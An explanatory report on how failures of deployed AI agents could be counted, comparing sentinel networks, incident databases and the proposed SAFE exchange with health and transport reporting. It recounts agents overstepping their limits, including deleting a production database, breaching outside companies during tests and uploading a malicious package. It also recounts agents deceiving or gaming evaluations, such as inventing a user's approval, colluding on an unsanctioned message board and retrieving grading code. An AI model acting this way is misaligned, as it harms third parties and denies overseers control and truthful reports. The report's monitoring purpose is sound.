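# Sentinel networks of AI deployers for tracking agent failures

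## Agents, deployers and sentinel monitoring

In public health, a *sentinel network* is a chosen set of clinics or laboratories that look for particular illnesses and report them in a standard way. Epidemiologists use it to estimate trends in a whole population from a few sites, mostly for illnesses such as influenza that are so common, or so often mild, that counting every case is impossible.

Companies that use AI agents could form a network on the same plan. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser, a file system or a payment account. Agents sometimes fail in ways that do damage, and outsiders learn about these failures largely from news stories, social media posts and announcements from the companies involved. In a sentinel network, selected companies would instead keep structured records of what their agents do, count failures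 by a common rule and pool the counts. The case for monitoring agents in use, as well as testing them beforehand, is that many risks depend on context. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that some risks may become apparent only after deployment, which limits what earlier tests can catch.

No working sentinel network for AI agents appears to exist as of December 2026, so most of the evidence on how one would perform comes from analogies with health, aviation, banking and computer security.

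### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The database held the live data that customers depend on, and PocketOS kept it with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it hit a credential mismatch. According to *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a press report in the public AI Incident Database, the agent tried to fix the mismatch without asking a person, by deleting a Railway storage volume that held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and one call to Railway's programming interface (API).

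Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists his complaints: Railway's API let a single call wipe a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach from staging into production. The outage lasted 30 hours, and the newest backup PocketOS could access was three months old. Railway later recovered the data. Tom's Hardware reported that the company also changed its API so that deletions become final only after 48 hours, as was already the case for deletions through its dashboard.

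PocketOS was the *deployer*, the organisation that puts an agent to work in its own operations or products. Anthropic was the *developer*, the company that trains the underlying model. Cursor and Railway were suppliers. Each could see part of what happened, but the deployer was in the best position to recognise it as a failure. Railway's systems received a valid call with a valid token, and plenty of customers delete volumes on purpose. PocketOS knew what the task was and that nobody wanted the data deleted.

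The evidence in such a case is in the deployer's *telemetry*, the data that a running system automatically records about its own activity. The most important part is the *trace*, the step-by-step record of one agent task, including its prompts, tool calls and results. For the PocketOS task, the trace would contain the original instruction, the credential error, whatever the model wrote before it acted, the deletion call and Railway's reply. Investigators need this record because a bad instruction, an attacker's hidden text and a wrong guess by the model could all lead to the same missing database and look alike from outside. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, attributes the PocketOS deletion to the agent's interpretation. Nobody told the agent to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing an unrelated problem.

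Crane's post about the deletion, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that the agent, when asked, listed the safety rules it had violated and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent's written account is weaker evidence than a trace. A language model asked to explain itself will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate, while a trace records the calls in the order they happened.

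The deletion counts as an *incident*, an event in which an agent's behaviour caused harm or broke a stated limit. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did no harm, or that a person or safeguard stopped in time. The same call, made by the same agent for the same bad reason, could have been a near miss if Railway's 48-hour delay had already applied to its API in April, because PocketOS could have undone the deletion quickly.

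### Four ways to learn of a failure

The public knows about the PocketOS failure because Crane chose to post about it on X on 25 April. Press coverage followed, and the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has an entry dated 27 April, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Gathering failures from what others choose to publish is called *passive collection*. If Crane had not written about the failure, there would probably be no entry. Later reports can also get details wrong. The press report in the AI Incident Database dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. The database's *Railway API* page gives the 24th, which agrees with Crane's "yesterday afternoon".

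*Spontaneous reporting* adds a standing channel to which anyone may send a report, with no fixed set of reporters and no count of the population at risk. Doctors use such a channel to report suspected side effects of medicines, and Gailmard and colleagues take the adverse event systems of health care and transport as a model for AI. Reporters don't have to find an audience, but somebody still has to notice the failure and take the trouble to report it.

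Under *mandatory reporting*, the law requires certain parties to notify an authority of events above some threshold. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the US standards agency NIST reserves "incident reporting" for formal notification of a government body, and calls the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments "information sharing". Some agent incidents may fall below the mandatory threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but officials in California said the break-in fell short of the state's mandatory threshold. LawAI reached a similar view in a commentary on an agent incident with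 limited monetary harm and no physical injury. It is unclear whether existing US state laws cover such an event, because the duty to report applies only if several contested conditions all hold at once.

In *sentinel surveillance*, public health authorities first choose clinics that are likely to see the illness and have the staff and laboratory access to recognise it. Every site uses the same *case definition*, the written criteria for counting a patient as a case. Sites report at fixed intervals, even when they have found no cases, and include the total number of patients they saw. In the US influenza network, for example, clinics send weekly reports of their total patient visits and the number of patients who had a fever with a cough or a sore throat.

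For AI agents, a *sentinel site* is a selected participant that looks for defined events and reports them in a standard form. It also reports its *exposure*, the amount of agent activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of tasks. A case definition might cover any task in which an agent deleted data that its instructions gave it no reason to touch. A report of zero cases in 50,000 tasks is a useful measurement because the site was looking for cases, whereas a lack of reports on an open channel can mean either that agents behaved well or that nobody reported the failures.

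A sentinel network finds only the kinds of failure its organizers chose to define, at the sites they chose to include, and they would be unlikely to choose a small startup like PocketOS. Passive collection did pick up the PocketOS deletion, within three days and at very little cost. How far a network's results apply beyond its members depends on its *representativeness*, meaning how closely the participating sites match all deployers in the features that affect failure rates.

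### Reading a count of incidents

Much of the design work on AI incident reporting concerns who reports what to whom. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and sorts reporting systems along seven dimensions: policy goal, the actors who submit and receive reports, type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, enforcement, anonymity, and what happens after a report. Exposure is not one of the seven. For learning from single cases it may not need to be. For trends it does, because of a simple identity:

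recorded incidents = tasks × failures per task × share of failures recorded

Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents do 1 billion tasks in some period, that they fail once per 100,000 tasks, and that 1% of failures end up in a public database. There are then 10,000 failures, and the database gains 100 incidents. In the next period, the number of tasks doubles, the failure rate halves, and the share of failures recorded doubles because journalists and users get better at noticing them.

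| Invented example | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 billion | 2 billion |
| Failures per task | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Failures that occurred | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of failures recorded | 1% | 2% |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 200 |

The count has doubled from 100 to 200, even though each task is half as likely to go wrong and the total number of failures has not changed. The count would also have doubled if usage and recording had stayed flat and agents had become twice as likely to fail. Nobody can tell from the count alone which of these happened, because usage, the failure rate and the share of failures recorded are all unknown.

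Dividing the number of recorded incidents by the number of tasks gives the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that are recorded. In the example, there are 100 incidents per billion tasks in the first period and 200 per two billion in the second, so both periods have one incident per 10 million tasks. This removes the misleading rise but also hides the real improvement, because the growth in recording exactly cancels it. Incidents per task track changes in the failure rate only if the recorded share stays constant, and calculating the failure rate itself requires knowing that share.

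A detection method's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures it catches. The argument for active search at fixed sites is that a sentinel site running the same checks on its traces every month can hope to keep its sensitivity roughly constant. It can also measure its sensitivity, for example by planting known failures and counting how many the checks catch. Neither is possible when monitoring relies on reports from journalists and social media users.

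The identity assumes that every recorded incident was a real failure and that nobody counted it twice. The first assumption is hard to meet when failures are rare. It depends on *specificity*, the share of failure-free tasks that a detection method correctly leaves unflagged, and even a tiny error rate over millions of these tasks can produce more false alarms than there are failures. The identity also has to be applied separately to each kind of failure. An outage that strands car rental customers for 30 hours is much more likely to reach the press than a wrong figure in an internal spreadsheet, so a shift from highly visible failures to less visible ones would lower the public count even if the total stayed the same.

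A second invented example helps in judging how large a network must be and how quickly it could give warning. Suppose the agents of 200 deployers carry out 10 million tasks a month in total, with 1 serious failure per 100,000 tasks, or 100 a month. An average member runs 50,000 tasks a month and has a serious failure about once every two months, which is far too rarely to see a trend in its own records. If public sources recorded 1% of failures, as in the first example, they would include one of the 100. If the members' checks caught 80%, the network would count 80. Because it would also know the number of tasks and the sensitivity of the checks, it could calculate the true rate as 80 ÷ (10 million × 0.8), or 1 per 100,000.

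### The SAFE proposal

The closest proposal to such a network so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that NVIDIA launched in July 2026, published it on 4 August as a request for comments. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) argues that the exchange is needed because companies tend to investigate AI security incidents internally and keep what they learn to themselves. SAFE would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, analyse them to find controls that repeatedly fail, and publish recommendations.

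The reportable events are mostly security breaches. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three: an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, it breaches confidential information, or it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. An agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse anyone from reporting. This clause clearly reflects several incidents that summer in which agents under test reached real companies' systems.

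Members would have to preserve the evidence. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) lists prompts, traces, tool calls, logs, configurations, the versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials, records of who approved what, and a complete timeline. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud or tool supplier had undermined a control the deployer relied on. In the PocketOS case, they would ask about the backups, which were on the same volume as the data.

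Under the draft, members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive mentions a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible exposure of their data. A confidential first report would go to SAFE within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days, where security, legal and investigative constraints allow, and an update on repairs within 90. The draft contains no formal *safe harbour* (a legal promise that reporting an event will not count against the reporter).

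Any deployer could take part, as could developers, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. The alliance had more than 120 members by early August. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) lists BlackRock, Capital One and Visa as members and notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. The absence of those three developers would hurt an exchange about laboratory tests more than one about everyday use, where deployers have much of the evidence.

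SAFE does not seem to have started work. On 2 September, the alliance came under the governance of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. At that point, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as its current request for comments. No adopted version or first round of reports had become public by early December 2026.

The US government has meanwhile set up its own channel. In October, NIST and two security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued voluntary guidance on handling incidents that arise while advanced agents are being trained or evaluated. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance's central term, "control incident", means that an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether or not anyone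 outside is affected. Actions caused mainly by an attacker's instructions do not qualify. The PocketOS deletion would fit this definition fairly well, but it happened in ordinary commercial use, which the guidance does not address. It fits SAFE's three main categories less well, because the agent used a working token on its own deployer's account and leaked nothing.

SAFE has some of the parts of a sentinel network. It would have known members, a common list of events and a standard of evidence, and its members would have to report incidents, which no open channel can require. But its members would be volunteers, not a sample chosen to represent deployers in general. Each report would begin with an incident that somebody had noticed, as in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, the voluntary and confidential scheme on which SAFE is modeled. None of the published descriptions of the draft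 mentions a count of the tasks given to agents or regular returns from members with nothing to report. If SAFE received 40 reports in one quarter and 80 in the next, its analysts might learn a great deal about why controls fail, but they could not tell whether agents had become more dangerous or members had given them twice as much work.

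## What public sources show about agent failures and what they miss

While SAFE remains a draft, outsiders who want to know how agents fail depend mostly on four public collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's incident monitor, a catalogue that the evaluator METR keeps, and the Loss of Control Observatory of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Deployers supply almost none of the material directly. The four collections also define an entry differently, which makes a trend in any of them harder to interpret than it looks.

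### Collections of published accounts

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, usually a link to a news story, and editors group reports of the same event under one numbered incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports there as of 13 October 2025. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 new incident numbers for February to April 2026, and the next roundup lists 148 for May to July. This 36% rise doesn't necessarily mean that more incidents occurred, because editors number incidents when they add them, and some new entries describe older events. The database also covers much more than agents. For example, Incident 1697, featured on the database's welcome page (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*), involved no agent but a Californian police officer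 who reportedly misused a licence-plate reader system to track a woman and her partners.

The OECD's monitor draws on news articles and relies on software for much of the judgement, including writing the summaries and the reasons for each label. The OECD warns that the entries do not represent its official views. Entries vary in what they count as an incident. One classes about 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an AI incident, because an outsourcing agreement and greater use of AI will cause them. OECD's *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026) combines breaches by models from four developers in a single entry. In OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), the software recorded a news story about the Observatory's monthly total of more than 300 incidents as one incident. Monthly counts of entries therefore mix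 job cuts, groups of breaches and reports of other people's statistics.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a much shorter list. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR grades each case on overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Twenty-five of the cases involve both overreach and deception.

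METR compiled the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eighteen of the cases are the ones METR's staff found most interesting in its own tests, which produced more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating. Another 24 come from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes alongside a new model) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Companies in the pilot shared the last two anonymously.

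The catalogue has 21 cases from Anthropic and no public cases from Google or Meta. Developers that write up their failures in detail contribute more cases, so this difference is not evidence that Anthropic's models misbehave more. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

### How the Observatory finds incidents

The Observatory looks for failures that newspapers never report. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the prototype, which searches X for users' posts that contain evidence of AI systems misbehaving. The paper focuses mainly on *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what users or developers want. It also counts behaviour that meets only half of that definition as "scheming-related", such as an agent openly deleting files against instructions. The prototype works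 in four steps.

1. Software collects posts that mention AI together with either a term connected with scheming or an expression of shock or fear. A post must also contain an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 this produced 3,391,950 posts.
2. A cheap language model reads every post and discards those that are clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep anything borderline. It discarded 94.6% and left 183,420. The paper's abstract calls these transcripts, but at this stage they are posts that a model thought worth a second look.
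3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the text in any screenshot and gives the post a score from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour, with an ordinary mistake the less likely explanation. The model has instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. Software groups posts with similar wording, then merges groups that involve the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, if their texts are at least slightly alike. The researchers check the larger groups by hand. This left 698 separate incidents.

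The last step, merging posts about the same incident, matters because one incident can generate many posts. Of the 895 posts, 112 were about an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, that deleted a user's emails and ignored commands to stop. Merging can also go too far. The software had combined six posts about Claude deleting data, but the researchers found that they described six unrelated events, including the loss of an app directory and the loss of a Downloads folder. The researchers also split up a group of five posts about the coding service Replit, but less convincingly. Going by their descriptions, two of those posts concern one deleted database, two concern one wiped codebase and the fifth is a round-up, yet all five were counted as separate incidents. Errors of that size hardly affect the total of 698 incidents.

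The scores deserve more caution. Nearly three quarters of the incidents (516) scored exactly 5, a level that allows for partial evidence or some doubts about credibility. Only one scored 8 and none scored 9. To test the scoring, the researchers had two experts rate 52 posts. They measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their joint score at 0.77, so the model is about as good a judge as an expert on posts like these. But a sample of 52 is too small to reveal a low rate of false alarms. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the 183,420 posts, those errors would account for about 370 of the 895 posts over the threshold, or some 40%.

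### What the control for attention rules out

Incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of the study to 319 in the last. Growing public interest in AI misbehaviour could cause such a rise even if agents behaved no differently, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the increase with two measures of how much people were talking about the subject.

| Posts on X | 12 Oct to 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb to 12 Mar 2026 | Growth |
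|---|---|---|---|
| AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Separate incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

The share of screened posts with credible evidence of an incident rose from 0.2% to 0.6%, so incidents grew faster than the posts that passed the screen, which increased about 1.7-fold. The difference in daily counts is also very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹²). This is good evidence that the rise in incidents didn't come simply from people posting more of the same mixture of complaints, jokes and real cases. A constant rate of false alarms is also an unlikely cause, since false alarms would have grown only in proportion to the number of posts.

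Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a roughly threefold increase, and any of the three factors behind a count of recorded incidents could be responsible. One is the amount of work people gave agents. OpenClaw came out in November 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released more capable agentic models before the study ended. If the people who post on X tripled their use of agents in those months, that could explain the whole remaining rise, even if tasks went wrong no more often than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept this, and say that estimating a model's propensity to scheme would require counting all the interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which their method cannot do.

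The share of failures that people post may have changed too, and the control series is a weak check on this. More than 99% of its posts contain no credible incident, so it mostly tracks people who talk about AI going wrong, who may not be the people who run agents. When a programmer who used to keep failures private posts a screenshot of one, that adds one incident to a monthly count of a few hundred, but only one post to a control series of about 50,000. A shift from chatbots to command-line agents would have a similar effect, because an agent's log makes a clear screenshot. A famous case would too, if it encouraged others to post their own.

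In later counts, how steep the increase looks depends on the starting month. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news item about the Observatory's August report, gives 158 incidents for June and 306 for July. In the 30 days to 7 August there were 338, or 11.3 a day, against an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. The total had reached 1,664 by 9 August. (The headline assigns all of these to 2026, but the text does not, and the total may include late 2025.) June works out at 5.3 a day, so the rate roughly halved between March and June, then nearly doubled in July. The rise to August is therefore steep when measured from October but small when measured from March. OpenAI also disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, which gave users a fresh reason to look for misbehaviour and post it. Without a matching figure for general discussion in those months, nobody can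 tell how much the disclosure contributed to July's increase.

### A comparison with car crashes

There is no independent count of agent failures to check any of these sources against, but there is one for self-driving cars. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous mileage once a year, with penalties for noncompliance. Abraham and colleagues compare these collision reports with the autonomous-vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, which come from the media.

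The database recorded between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the state between 0 and 22 collisions. Even a good press-based collection would miss minor collisions, so a gap in the counts is expected. The more serious problem is that the two series hardly moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one, so variation in one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting does not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series against the other by up to six months raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

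They also asked whether the two sources would lead a regulator to the same diagnosis. Borrowing from epidemiology, they defined six phases for a type of incident, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rare cases and rapid expansion to problems that are endemic or under control. They then applied the same rules to both series and compared the phases month by month. The phases matched in 15.3% of months. Some matches would happen by luck, and given how often each series fell into each phase, luck alone would produce 9.7%. *Cohen's kappa*, written κ, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve:

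κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Here the phases matched in about 13 of 85 months, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Much of the disagreement came from a lack of press coverage. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while the rules never placed the state's series in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so those months could not match whatever happened on the roads.

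The exact figures are uncertain. The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months rather than 85, and it gives a minimum of zero collisions a month but states elsewhere that every month had at least one. The two sources also seem to differ in scope, which may explain part of their disagreement, because the database includes some incidents outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision.

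From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was almost flat, while the number per million miles the cars drove fell by 0.023 each month. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing fleets, not worsening safety, account for the incidents. This is plausible, but the evidence for a decline is weak (p = 0.274). If the true rate were constant, a trend at least this strong would still appear more than a quarter of the time. Dividing by miles also doesn't correct for crashes that never reach the press, and their share is unknown.

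Reading the incident reports was more informative than applying statistical methods to counts of them. Abraham and colleagues excluded the Tesla cases, focused on California and used the reports to reconstruct which companies were driving there. Waymo's first incident appeared in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 showed that its competitor Cruise had begun to deploy, and one in October 2023 led to Cruise's exit. They judge that this history identifies when the riskiest period began and ended. This was not a blind test, because they had also analysed the state's data. As they acknowledge, they recovered changes in how much driving took place. They could not determine from the reports whether each mile had become safer.

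An expert on agents could do something similar with product launches. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that Meta's agent system Muse quickly passed four million users after its September release. Figures like these show roughly when exposure jumped, but not how many tasks the agents carried out or what the tasks were.

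The car result applies only partly to agents. The AI Incident Database relies on the press for agent failures as it does for crashes, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that it had captured only a small fraction of the incidents they collected, so a trend in its agent entries deserves the same distrust. Outsiders probably see an even smaller share of agent failures than of crashes, because a failure such as a deleted table happens inside a company's systems rather than on a public street. On the other hand, random variation alone would weaken any correlation in a series that never exceeds 4 a month, and this is less of a problem for a collector that finds 300 incidents a month. The figures 0.123 and 0.062 describe one technology in one state, and there is no good reason to use them to estimate how well posts on X track agent failures.

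Abraham and colleagues also tried their method on deepfakes, which, like agents, have no mandatory count. They measured exposure by the popularity of eight open-source deepfake tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. After adjusting for this and for media attention, they found a lasting increase in risk from March 2022, about a year before the raw count rose sharply. The result held when they varied the model's settings, but without an independent record nobody can check whether it is right. Such caveats tend to get lost once a finding leaves the database. The paper describes how a blog post there called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and how a *Guardian* headline four days later attributed the claim to a "study".

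### The case for open collection

Passive collection measures trends poorly, but a single well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure exists. For that purpose, passive collection has advantages that a network of companies would struggle to match.

Public reports can reveal failures that nobody had thought to define. The highest-scoring incident in the Observatory's data began when an agent submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then wrote and published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. In another case, Claude generated a message approving a deployment, went ahead with it, and later attributed the message to the user. Gemini, in a mode that allowed it only to plan, reportedly started a second agent with permission to change files. A sentinel site that looked only for unwanted deletions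 would have missed the attack on the maintainer and Gemini's second agent. It might have recorded Claude's deployment, which deleted files, but its case definition would not have covered the invented approval. The Observatory has a model rate how new each behaviour is to safety researchers so that surprises stand out, and the organisers of a network could use the results to write new case definitions.

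Open collection also reaches people no network would recruit. The Observatory's incidents involve products from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and Moonshot, and many come from individuals who run agents on their own machines. The Observatory needs no contract or consent, so a developer cannot keep its product out by declining to join, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had declined to join SAFE by early August. A small team can run the tools, which are four sets of scripts and commercially available models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that such a system could pick up a new incident within minutes, while entries in conventional databases can take weeks or months to appear.

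Public accounts can also lead companies to fix a problem without needing to know how often it occurs. A user's complaint on X about Replit's agent forced the company to update it, and Railway changed its API after the PocketOS deletion.

These strengths depend on someone seeing the failure and being free to talk about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect professional developers to under-report heavily, because their employers' confidentiality rules may stop them from posting transcripts. These developers work for the companies that a sentinel network would approach. The method also favours failures that look dramatic in a screenshot, and users without technical knowledge may not recognise a failure.

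### Breaches that developers found in their own records

Details of an agent failure can remain hidden until someone investigates, as happened in summer 2026. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, summarised OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in in July. According to that account, several models had combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's live systems, and had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and steal test solutions. METR's subsequent *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers. Protecting the answers would not stop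 agents trying to learn how the grading works. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigators to establish after such incidents which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

Other developers soon found cases of their own. Matias and Zhang write that nobody had previously "discovered or disclosed" these, wording that could describe companies that had not looked or companies that had kept quiet. Anthropic reported three incidents in July and had disclosed four by 9 September. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case. Google took longest, announcing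 on 18 September that Gemini had breached three companies' systems in May, according to Millar's *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (2026). The OECD monitor's combined entry of 10 August names OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot, but not Google, whose breaches had happened about three months earlier.

One of Anthropic's cases shows why outsiders would have had trouble working out what happened. During a hacking exercise, Claude found setup instructions that told developers to install a Python package that did not exist, so it created a malicious package and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that the package was live for about an hour and ran on fifteen real systems whose owners had no connection with the test. Anthropic's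 trace shows that Claude had noted in its reasoning that this would be an actual attack on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was staged and carried on. The owner of one of those systems might have found the malicious code but little to suggest that a language model under test had written it.

Some failures have no outside victim. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, and nobody outside the company was in a position to notice. OpenAI describes the incident in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

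By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes with outside researchers, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Axios also reported that the problem was "orders of magnitude more complex than what is publicly known". These episodes are not confirmed incidents, and many may turn out to be harmless. Still, there are far more of them than the 148 incidents of every kind that the AI Incident Database added between May and July.

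All these breaches happened in tests or internal runs. The agents in the hacking exercises had instructions to attack something, which few deployers would give, so the cases cannot show how often agents fail in ordinary use. The developers could also search the records of all their own test runs together. No single deployer can do the same for agents in commercial use, because the traces are spread across thousands of companies, and searching many of them would require those companies to cooperate.

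METR's catalogue gives some reason to think such a search would be productive. None of its 44 incidents involved an agent that effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR believes that routine monitoring could have caught every one. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear in the catalogue.

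## Monitored networks against open reporting in health and banking

Searching the traces of many deployers would cost far more than reading posts on X. Medicine and banking can help show whether monitored networks are worth the extra cost. In both fields, monitored networks and open reporting systems have run side by side for decades, and the two have occasionally been used to answer the same question.

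### Bleeding reports about a new drug

Dabigatran, sold as Pradaxa, prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in October 2010 as an alternative to warfarin, which doctors had prescribed for more than 50 years. Both drugs reduce blood clotting, so both can cause serious bleeding.

In 2011, the FDA's spontaneous reporting system received 3,781 reports of serious events with dabigatran, including 542 deaths, and 1,106 with warfarin, including 72 deaths, according to counts by the drug-safety publication QuarterWatch cited in NEJM (2012). Yet in the 18,000-patient trial that supported dabigatran's approval, major bleeding had been about equally common with the two drugs. Either dabigatran was more dangerous in ordinary practice than in the trial, or people were more likely to report problems with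 it.

The FDA (2011) warned that comparing the two counts was of limited value. Whether anyone reports a side effect depends on how long the drug has been on sale, whether the label mentions the effect and how much publicity there has been. For example, a doctor whose patient bleeds on warfarin is unlikely to report it, having seen it before.

To get actual rates, the FDA queried Mini-Sentinel, a pilot network that analyses the insurance records of participating health plans. Mini-Sentinel's *Modular Program Report* describes the design. The query selected patients with atrial fibrillation who started either drug between October 2010 and December 2011, and who in the previous 183 days had taken neither drug and had no bleed of the kind being studied. It then added up the days each patient was on the drug and counted hospital and emergency diagnoses of bleeding in the gut or the brain.

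The 10,599 new users of dabigatran had 16 gut bleeds in 1.03 million days, or 1.6 per 100,000 days. The 43,541 new users of warfarin had 160 in 4.57 million days, or 3.5 per 100,000. Brain bleeds were rarer, with 8 on dabigatran and 109 on warfarin, and the rate was again lower on dabigatran, at 0.8 against 2.4 per 100,000 days. Ross Southworth, Reichman and Unger (2013), in *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*, discussed the unusually high rate of reports. According to NEJM CardioExchange's *FDA Officials Calm Concerns Over Excessive Bleeding with Dabigatran* (2013), they attributed it to "stimulated reporting", meaning that the drug's novelty had made people more vigilant. They also looked for signs that doctors were using the drug outside its labelled directions and found none.

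That would be a clean win for the network if the story had ended in 2013. But the FDA (2014) then published a larger study of more than 134,000 patients aged 65 or over in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, and its result for gut bleeding went the other way. Converted to the same unit, the two sets of rates look like this:

| Bleeds per 1,000 patient-years | Dabigatran | Warfarin |
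|---|---|---|
| Brain, Mini-Sentinel | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| Brain, Medicare | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| Gut, Mini-Sentinel | 5.7 | 12.8 |
| Gut, Medicare (major bleeds) | 34.2 | 26.5 |

The figures for bleeding in the brain agree closely. For bleeding in the gut, Mini-Sentinel found less than half the rate with dabigatran as with warfarin, whereas the Medicare study found a rate 28% higher after adjustment (95% confidence interval 14% to 44%). Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a rough calculation from the 16 and 160 events gives a ratio of 0.44, with a 95% interval of about 0.26 to 0.74, which excludes equal rates.

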